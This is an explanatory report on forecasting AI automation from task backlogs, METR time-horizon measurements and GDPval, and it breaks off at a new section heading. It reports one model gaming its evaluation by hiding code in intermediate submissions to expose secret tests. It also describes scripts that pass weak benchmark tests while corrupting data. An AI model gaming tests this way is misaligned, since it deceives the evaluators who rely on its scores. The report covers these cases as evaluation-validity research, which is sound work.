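# Real Organizational Task Backlogs as Instruments for Forecasting Automation

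## Task backlogs and what a forecast of automation needs

Organizations keep written lists of the work they have to do. Software teams usually keep theirs in an issue tracker, a program such as Jira or GitHub Issues that has a separate entry, called an issue or a ticket, for each bug, request or chore. Other trades use work orders, case files or job sheets. The requested items that nobody has finished yet make up the backlog, and the finished items make up the completed log.

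Task backlogs matter for forecasting automation, meaning when AI systems will do work that people now do. Forecasters have mostly extrapolated scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Because people write tickets to get something done rather than to test a machine, a backlog should be closer to the work being forecast, though how much closer depends on what the tickets contain.

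### One ticket, from complaint to release

According to *Memory and Resource Leak Defects and their Repairs in Java Projects* (2018), a Jira ticket carries a title, a description, comments, dates, links to the code that fixed the problem, and labels for type, status, priority and resolution. *Mining Issue Trackers* (2024) adds the creator, the assignee responsible for the work, and any watchers who want to hear about changes. Jira also keeps a dated history of every edit to every field.

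The record of a closed bug looks like a full account of what happened. *The Secret Life of Bugs* (Aranda and Venolia, 2009) compared the records of ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft with their actual histories. Aranda and Venolia copied out everything in each record, then reconstructed the history by working backwards through emails, documents and interviews with 26 people.

A customer reported one of the ten bugs, support staff passed it on because they could not settle it themselves, and it was fixed. Before anyone changes the code, somebody has to work out the cause and decide what to do about it. The bug also needs an owner, often after some argument over whose code is at fault, and the owner has to find the colleagues who know that code. After the change, the organization has to agree to accept the result. People have to keep each other informed throughout. The release of the changed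 software to customers may come weeks after the ticket closes.

The record of this bug listed 17 events and 8 people. Emails and other electronic traces brought the count to 78 events. The researchers found 149 by reading all of this evidence closely and piecing it together, and interviews brought the totals to 220 events and 41 people. The record had no link to the changed code. It also had no entries for weeks after a burst of minute-by-minute updates, and the reason was not in the ticket.

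This was the most complicated of the ten bugs, and the only one that Aranda and Venolia did not pick at random. In five of the other cases, the record alone held more than half of the events. But for each of the four bugs with the most events, the record held less than a fifth of them. This is awkward for a forecaster, because the biggest jobs were the least completely recorded.

A task's opening and closing dates are also a poor guide to how many hours it took. One documentation bug stayed open for 320 days but had activity on only 12 of them.

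Aranda and Venolia also surveyed Microsoft staff about the last bug each had helped to close, and 110 replied. Where the fix had involved new code, 23% of the tickets had no link to it. The description of the root cause was missing, incomplete or wrong in 26% of cases, and the record of what people had done about the bug had the same problems in 35%. The ticket's official owner was driving the work in only 34% of cases. The evidence is old and comes from one company, and only 7% of the staff who received the survey answered it. Aranda and Venolia suspected that open-source projects lose less of this information because they communicate mostly in writing.

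Tickets also depend on one another, and trackers record those dependencies poorly. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) points out that if someone mentions issue B in a comment on issue A without using the linking feature, a reader of issue B sees no sign of the connection. In large, long-lived projects, missing and inconsistent links lead to an incomplete overall view, according to *Improved management of issue dependencies in issue trackers of large collaborative projects* (2021). An AI system given only the text of one ticket lacks the memory that often lets team members fill these gaps.

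### Backlog, completed log and the work on neither

A forecaster could draw test tasks from the backlog or from the completed log. A completed entry has a human result to compare against, but the log contains only what teams thought worth finishing and were able to finish. Closed entries also aren't always done, and three of the ten Microsoft bugs were closed without a fix. In one case the software was behaving as designed, in another nobody could reproduce the failure, and the third was mistakenly labeled "Won't Fix" instead of "By Design". A backlog contains the work that people still want, including the vague and unpopular requests that a completed log tends to lack. But its entries have no human result to compare against and no known hours of work, and nobody will ever do some of them.

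Trackers also omit work that never gets a ticket. For a forecast of automation, the target population is all the work the forecast makes a claim about. A tracker is a sampling frame (the list a sample comes from) that covers only part of that population. The six software projects in *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) give an idea of how much is missing. In Derby, a database, 553 of 3,735 commits (recorded changes to the code), or 15%, had no link to a ticket. In Maven, a tool for building software, the figure was about 76%. Some of those commits may have had a ticket that nobody linked, so the percentages are closer to an upper limit on unticketed changes than to a measurement of them. But they cover only work that ended in code, and leave out work such as answering a colleague's questions, which produces no commit and usually no ticket.

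### The quantity to forecast

A forecast needs a definite quantity to predict. A reasonable choice is the share of working hours that AI could take over whole. Number the tasks in the target population. Let hᵢ be the hours that task i takes a person, and let aᵢ(t) be 1 if the person responsible for the work would accept AI output for task i at time t without rework, and 0 if not. Then

A(t) = Σ hᵢ·aᵢ(t) / Σ hᵢ

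A(t) is the total hours of the tasks on which AI output is good enough to use, divided by the total hours of all the tasks. Nobody can test AI on every task, so a forecaster estimates A(t) from a sample.

The share of work that the same AI appears to automate can vary widely with the choice of tasks and how they are weighted, as an invented example shows. A team closes 22 tickets in a month. Twenty are bug fixes that take an hour each, and two are new features that take forty hours each. The AI's work is acceptable on eighteen of the fixes and on neither feature. Counted by ticket, the AI has done 82% of the work. Counted by hours, it has done 18 out of 100, or 18%. If a tester keeps only the bug fixes, because a program can score those automatically, the result is 90%. If the tester instead counts all the hours and adds sixty hours of planning, review and support that had no tickets and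 that the AI did not help with, the result is 11%.

Real occupations show the same effect. The January Economic Index report from Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, uses a related measure called "effective AI coverage", which multiplies Claude's success rate on each task by that task's share of the worker's time. Claude users brought it only two of the nine tasks in a data entry job, yet the job ranked among the highest on effective coverage because one of the two, typing in data from documents, takes up most of the day. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks but not the longest, hands-on research with laboratory equipment, so their effective coverage was lower than the task count would suggest.

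Effective coverage is not A(t), though. Anthropic obtained its success rates by having Claude assess conversation transcripts, without checking whether users' employers would have accepted the output. The rates may also reflect which tasks users choose to bring. Anthropic notes that if users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the rates will be too high for the full range of work.

The all-or-nothing aᵢ is deliberately strict. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried leading models on its own staff's tasks. The best output met 65% of the grading criteria, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) still counted it as a failure because a person would have had to find and fix each mistake.

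Because its definition is strict, A(t) leaves out assistance. A tool that cuts a forty-hour job to ten hours adds nothing to A(t) if a person must still finish the job, even though it saves the employer thirty hours. An earlier Epoch AI review of automation forecasts separates full automation of a task from partial automation, which makes the worker more productive, and from deskilling, which lets a less skilled worker do it. The review found that much of the literature on measuring automatability does not keep them apart. People who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task, according to polling cited in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). A low A(t) is therefore compatible with large savings, and a forecast should state whether it is predicting A(t) or savings.

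A(t) measures whether AI output would be acceptable if someone asked for it, not whether firms have adopted AI. Adoption also depends on price, regulation, habit and the difficulty of changing workflows, so a task can have an aᵢ of 1 for years while a company still pays a person to do it. Most of the methods in Epoch AI's review assess whether automation is possible "in principle" and ignore these practical factors. Apart from expert surveys, they also rate some tasks as more automatable than others without giving dates.

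### Ambiguity, context dependence and integration work

Some features of ordinary work make aᵢ hard to judge, or put hours where no list shows them.

Ambiguity is the degree to which a task leaves its goal or success criterion unstated. "Tidy up the shared drive before the audit" is ambiguous because the person asking may want old files deleted or may want them kept. Two honest judges could disagree about whether the job was done, so aᵢ itself is uncertain.

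Context dependence is the degree to which a task needs knowledge that its written description lacks. "Order the usual lunch for Thursday's board meeting" is clear to an assistant who knows the caterer and remembers which director cannot eat nuts, but a stranger could not do it. For such tasks, aᵢ depends as much on what the AI has access to as on how capable it is. The same model may fail when given only the ticket but succeed if it can also read the office's email.

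Integration work is the review, correction, coordination, release and upkeep needed to put an output to use. Translating a clinic's leaflet may take an afternoon, but then a pharmacist must check the doses, a designer fit the longer text on the page, receptionists throw out the old copies, and somebody update the translation when the advice changes. Little of this work appears under the backlog entry "translate leaflet", so a forecaster who takes the hours from that entry will give the task too little weight and may leave the integration work out of the total.

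### The streetlight argument

Anson Ho's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, February 2026) compares AI testing to the old joke about a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, not because he dropped them there. Researchers want benchmarks they can run quickly, regularly and without human effort, which restricts them to "clean", close-ended tasks. The scores therefore track progress on work that is easy to score, and forecasts become less reliable when they extend those scores to other work.

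Ho's main example is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations. Soon after its release, GPT-5.2 matched human experts on it, while the economic effects of AI remained small. Slow adoption would produce the same gap even if the benchmark measured capability perfectly, which weakens the gap as evidence against the benchmark. GDPval also only partly fits Ho's description. Its tasks are clean, but its grading is neither quick nor automatic. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that human experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. Each task comes as a single written prompt with the relevant files attached, and the AI returns one set of outputs. It cannot ask what the client meant, and there are no company policies or half-finished projects to take into account. Better grading alone would therefore not free a test from the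 streetlight effect, because the tasks would also have to be written differently.

A defender of benchmarks can reply that they are still informative if AI improves at the work they don't test along with the work they do. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to go with practical usefulness, though they think a perfect score would mean workers delegating and checking more, not AI doing whole jobs. Scores on different benchmarks also correlate strongly, as *9 big questions* notes. But most of those benchmarks set narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematical problem, so the correlation is weak evidence about messier work. If AI is behind on messy work by a steady number of years, a forecaster can correct for the delay. If the delay is growing, the benchmark trend will give dates that are too early. Finding out which is the case requires testing AI on messy work.

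Ho proposes giving up some rigor by having AI attempt tasks that people really do, asking whether you would use the results, and repeating the exercise as models improve. He tried this on three tasks from Epoch and admits that three tasks do not represent his job. He also warns that a job changes as AI takes over parts of it. If AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the hard part of making a podcast would become understanding those questions and asking good follow-ups during the recording. A(t) for a fixed list of tasks would rise, but the list would be out of date.

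Several kinds of evidence fall between a clean benchmark and a full account of an organization's work. Researchers have measured the length of the tasks AI can complete and built tests from occupational databases, old tickets, and paid freelance projects. They have also tried AI on their own organizations' work, run randomized experiments with developers, and studied records of what AI does inside firms.

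## Time horizons measured on curated tasks

The best-known measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the task length, in hours of human work, at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The hours measure how hard the task is, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

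### From timed attempts to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as spotting the shell script among four file names, take a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

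The researchers first had people do the tasks. For all but the shortest, they hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same instructions and tools that the agents would get, and paid bonuses for finishing and for speed. They collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

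Each agent then attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if it reached a threshold that represented human performance. Finally they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each agent's results:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit estimates h, the agent's 50% horizon, and β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

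An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, about the average on METR's tasks with base-2 logarithms, has a σ(0.6), or 65%, chance of completing a one-hour task, which is one halving below its horizon. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the chance falls to σ(−1.2), or 23%. The chance is 80% for a task of about 24 minutes, which is 2.3 halvings below the horizon. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

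A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A forecaster could use the curve to estimate A(t), the share of working hours that AI could take over entirely. In one month, the invented team in the previous section closed 20 fixes that took one hour each and two features that took 40 hours each. The agent above would have a 65% chance of completing each fix and a 7% chance of completing each feature, so it would be expected to cover between 18 and 19 of the team's 100 hours. This estimate holds only if the team's hours are the kind that METR measures, its tasks are similar in type to METR's and no messier, and the team would accept any work that passes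 the automated grader.

A ticket's hours also have to be for a single job. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as one-hour tasks, because many people could work on them in parallel. A ticket that bundles several unrelated requests is therefore easier for an agent than a single job of the same total length.

### Published values and the 16-hour ceiling

The 50% horizon of the leading models rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

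By the end of 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR nine months after the paper, one of its main authors asked readers to take that interval seriously and said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The intervals were wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In January METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours on it, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. In March METR (2026) reported a mistake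 in its regularization, the part of the curve fitting that holds back extreme estimates. Fixing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 8, 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. METR added the warning along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs many tasks of about that length.

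Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tried on the same agent software. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, 71 hours (with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

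On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest results, which include measurements on much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the original trend.

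Errors in the human completion times affect a single horizon much more than they affect the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

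METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human contractors, they got a horizon of about 1.5 hours, although they had paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. They think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on.

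Task length predicts difficulty for AI better over some ranges than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose almost as METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. In a backlog full of small tickets, a ticket's length does little to predict whether an AI can do it.

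### Whose hours they are

METR measures a task's length by the hours it would take a skilled newcomer, comparable to a new hire or a freelance contractor. It warns that someone who already knows the project would be faster.

Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so they split it. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, asked outside contractors to do some of the same work, and ran three models on all of the work. Unlike most benchmark builders, they allowed issues that a program could not check. Maintainers scored each solution as they would a pull request. A score of 1 meant they could merge it as it was, 0.75 that it had only trivial faults, 0.25 that it needed small changes before merging, and 0 that it needed fundamental rework. The model scores below are averages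 over 5 to 12 runs.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1.0) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first job | 235 min | not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min (1.0), on a slight variant | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
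| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. Apart from its title, issue 8 consisted of one sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." That was enough for a maintainer, who finished in 20 minutes. A contractor spent almost two hours on it and produced work that the maintainers could not merge. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten files, and the models never completed it in about 30 runs.

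The models' success rates roughly matched the curve's predictions from the contractors' times but were lower than its predictions from the maintainers' times. Contractors often struggled because they did not know the project's tools, while the models handled the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the code.

The sample has only four comparisons, all from one repository, and the models are from 2024. Newer models would presumably do better on these issues, but the gap between the two groups of people does not depend on the models.

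The gap is probably smaller on long jobs. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Most of the time needed to learn a code base is also spent only once. METR's contractors, however, were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make its task lengths too short.

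This matters to anyone comparing a time horizon with an organization's own records, which usually contain the hours of experienced staff. At the ratios in the table, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between one and three hours of a maintainer's work.

The choice of whose time defines a task's length can change the trend in time horizons as well as their level. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from old GitHub issues, includes estimates of how long its tasks would take an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four tasks with estimates under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. With these estimates, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too short for the easy tasks, which would make weaker models look worse than they were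 and progress look faster.

The maintainers also timed their reviews, which averaged 3.5 minutes per submission, against 8 minutes for contractors. They agreed with one another much more closely than the contractors did, with correlations of 88% to 91% compared with 50% to 60%. Easy issues took less time to review than hard ones, but the time saved on a five-minute fix is still small after review.

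### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues also tried to measure how much their tasks differ from ordinary work. They listed 16 features that make a task "messy", such as depending on a resource that runs out, having success criteria that the instructions only partly state, or offering no way to check an answer along the way. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each of the longer tasks had, and the number of features was the task's messiness score.

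The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Among tasks of similar length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8%. Yet success grew as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, rising by 40 percentage points in both groups on tasks of under an hour between January 2023 and May 2025. If the same were true of all work, a forecaster could treat messiness as a fixed delay. But the evidence covers only scores up to 8, below the range of the research paper, and models up to 2025. The researchers also chose messiness features that they expected to be hard for the models of the time, so the penalty may be wrong for later ones.

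One experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will make a task harder for an AI. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of documents, and the question named the report that contained it. In the messier version, the researchers gave the files meaningless names and left the report's name out of the question. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, which differed slightly from the file's name, and guessed when it found nothing. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

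The November 2026 results include tasks that depend on judgment. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the test designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

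That same week OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret the gap. METR has found that agents' results drop substantially when people, rather than a program, judge the whole output, which fits what maintainers have found when reviewing code that passes its tests.

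### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applies the same kind of curve to nine existing benchmarks, using results from models up to 2025. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

Time horizons on software, mathematics contests and science questions were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where an agent operates programs or websites through their ordinary interface, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 100-minute horizon on software would therefore have had a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on a clerk's work in a desktop program. Computer-use horizons were about two years behind the others but growing about as fast.

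Poor mouse control may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of failures on that computer-use benchmark to inaccurate clicks. But horizons were also short on the other computer-use benchmark, WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text. METR considers its horizon estimate for OSWorld very uncertain, because it had to assume the slope and had no second benchmark of the same kind to check the estimate against.

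Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. The METR author's later note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

In some domains a time horizon makes no sense, because longer tasks are not harder for AI. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones. Similarly, on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, o1 was about as likely to succeed on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. An organization that wants to estimate time horizons from its own records should first check that the hours or prices in them predict where AI fails.

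### Objections to the tasks, and METR's replies

METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two, which the note acknowledges could bias the results. Training on similar tasks is another problem. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but its published descriptions and examples show what kinds of task they are. AI developers can write similar ones and, if a program can grade them, use them for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for each success. To avoid overstating how well models do on real work, METR would have to write tasks more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which the note acknowledges is hard.

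Kwa and colleagues list further differences from real work. A program scored every task in the 2025 suite, which rules out much work that is hard to grade. No task involved cooperating or competing with anyone, and few penalized a single mistake or required the agent to ration a limited resource. Because the tasks included no back-and-forth with a person, it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that the AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or that it could do the job completely alone.

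METR's main reply is that the growth rate matters more than the exact horizon of any model. Models would reach one-month tasks about 0.6 years later if o1's horizon were half the measured 39 minutes, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long. The messiness results give this reply limited support, since they showed a difference in level but none in growth.

Even a correct horizon does not show how much work an organization can hand over to AI. For some jobs an AI is worth using only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. The note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. Doubling the horizon also would not double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer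 to fix. To measure how much AI speeds up people's work, researchers would need to know how much time those people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing the rest by hand. That information has to come from sources such as screen recordings or the logs of coding tools.

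## Occupational task databases and the tests built from them

METR's tasks are mostly software work, which few people do for a living. Forecasting automation in the rest of the economy requires a list of what people do at work. In the United States, the usual choice is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists short task statements for each of about 1,000 occupations. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, count 18,796 statements in release 30.2.

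A typical statement is a single line, such as "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests", which is listed for both penetration testers and information security engineers. The ratings come from questionnaires in which people who hold the job, or know it well, mark whether a task is relevant, how often they do it (on a seven-point scale from yearly or less to hourly or more) and how important it is (on a five-point scale).

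A forecast of A(t), the share of working hours that AI could take over entirely, would need to weight each task by the hours it takes. O\*NET does not record those hours, so researchers have to build a substitute from its ratings. For OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) divided each of three ratings by its maximum and averaged the results.

These weights can differ greatly from the hours a task takes. For example, a hypothetical bookkeeper checks the till every working day, which takes ten minutes, or 40 hours a year. She also closes the annual accounts, which takes two weeks, or 80 hours. If everyone calls both tasks relevant and rates the till check 4 for importance and the accounts 5, the till check gets a weight of 0.84 and the accounts 0.71, even though the accounts take twice as many hours.

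### Exposure scores

Economists have used the statements to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI. Experts or a language model judge whether AI could help with the task in each statement, and economists combine the judgments into a score for the occupation. Most of the tasks are clearly digital or physical, so this method can sort thousands of them with little effort.

The scores rank tasks but do not forecast when an AI system will do any of them, because nobody tries the tasks. A rater only compares a one-line description of the work with a general idea of what AI can do. Repeating the exercise a year later would not solve the problem, since the scores could change because AI improved or because the rater had a different opinion. The bar for exposure can also be low. One study, discussed below, had GPT-4 pick out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time.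 A worker could be fully exposed by that standard and still do 90% of the job.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks written by professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation met that description if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, by weight, as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include compliance officers, editors and real estate agents, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

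The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in the occupation and 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each expert wrote a request based on work they had done, attached any files it needed and supplied the finished product. They matched their requests to O\*NET statements so that the requests covered a range of the occupation's work. Other experts then reviewed each task about five times.

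The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the scores come from these. One is to create a form that a government office could use to judge the risk of giving an applicant a federal grant. The median published task takes a professional five hours and the longest takes 100 hours.

Experts from the same occupation graded the work. They received the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them the professional's, and ranked the work. Each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect, because models have recognizable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders also disagreed fairly often, with 71% agreement on a scale that gives half credit when only one of two graders calls a tie.

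Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with graders judging its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. The top score had risen to 70.9% by December 2025, a figure Arora (2025) examined alongside sample tasks in *GDPVAL*, and it later reached about 74%. Because ties count in the model's favor, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%.

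GDPval is now less prominent. The score tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, do not include it. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how it compares models, Artificial Analysis lists its own version of GDPval among additional evaluations, outside its main index.

### Why parity did not transform the economy

Part of the explanation is in GDPval's own data. An employer who gets a deliverable from a model still has to find out whether it is any good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the expected time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the job personally if it falls short:

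T = M + R + (1 − w) · H

H is the expert's time for the task, which averaged 404 minutes. R is the time to review the model's work, which averaged 109 minutes. M is the model's running time, and w is the chance that its work is good enough, estimated by the model's win rate. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 39%, so T comes to about 360 minutes. This makes the expert only 1.12 times faster, even though GPT-5 finished its own work 90 times faster than the expert.

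| Model | Win rate | Speed-up ignoring review | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o would have slowed the expert down. With the later score of 70.9% in the same formula and the other times unchanged, the speed-up is only about 1.75 times. Even a model that never failed could give a speed-up of at most 3.7 times if review took 109 minutes.

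The estimate may overstate the effect of failures. It assumes that the expert starts again whenever the model's work is worse than a professional's, but worse work is often usable. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. However, the formula leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses. Review times in an office could also differ from those of paid graders.

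GDPval's self-contained prompts also make the tasks easier for the model. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out where in the files to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, even though it still had all the files, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. A ticket in a real backlog would have the same ambiguity and dependence on context.

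GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. The published tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14%. Models won most often on tasks of less than two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so a win rate that counts each task equally will overstate the share of hours those wins represent.

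Firms also differ greatly in how much they use the AI tools available to them. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the 10% of business customers that used its models most heavily generated 8.3 times as much output per active user in June as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI suggests that many organizations still use simple chat assistants. Output volume is a poor measure of value, as OpenAI admits, but a large gap in how much firms use similar tools is consistent with slow adoption.

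### The tested task and the claim about work

Hua and colleagues propose a way to track such differences. For each benchmark, they record the kind of work it represents, the conditions under which the model does it, what the work must leave for the next person, and which part of that the score checks. If the grading ignores something that the task's instructions or the benchmark's own claims require, they call the omission an evaluation gap, which the benchmark's makers should fix or disclose. If the requirement comes only from how the work is done in practice, they call the omission a scope boundary. The score is then valid for what it measures but doesn't support a broader claim.

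The grant form task has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. In a real grants office, somebody would have to sign off the form and file it for auditors. These steps are neither part of the GDPval task nor something GDPval is presented as testing, so their absence is a scope boundary. The prompt also requires a form that works for all types of applicant, but the published scoring rubric doesn't cover this requirement, which is an evaluation gap. The expert comparisons are less affected because they consider the whole document. Hua and colleagues examined only one GDPval task in this way, so the example does not show how common such gaps are in the other tasks.

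Hua and colleagues looked more closely at APEX-SWE, a software benchmark graded by programs. One task asks the model to write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. They wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first user, and the third uploaded the right users with scrambled email addresses. All three scripts passed all six tests, because none of the tests compared the uploaded list with the original. After one line was added to the tests, all three failed. Hua and colleagues then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type and found that a model could change the source data and still pass in 13 of them.

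For a forecaster, these are errors in aᵢ, which is 1 only if the person responsible would accept the work. An employer who found invented people in a customer list would not accept it. A benchmark with this flaw overstates performance even on the narrow task it tests. This error is separate from any difference between the benchmark's tasks and an organization's.

### Agents' Last Exam

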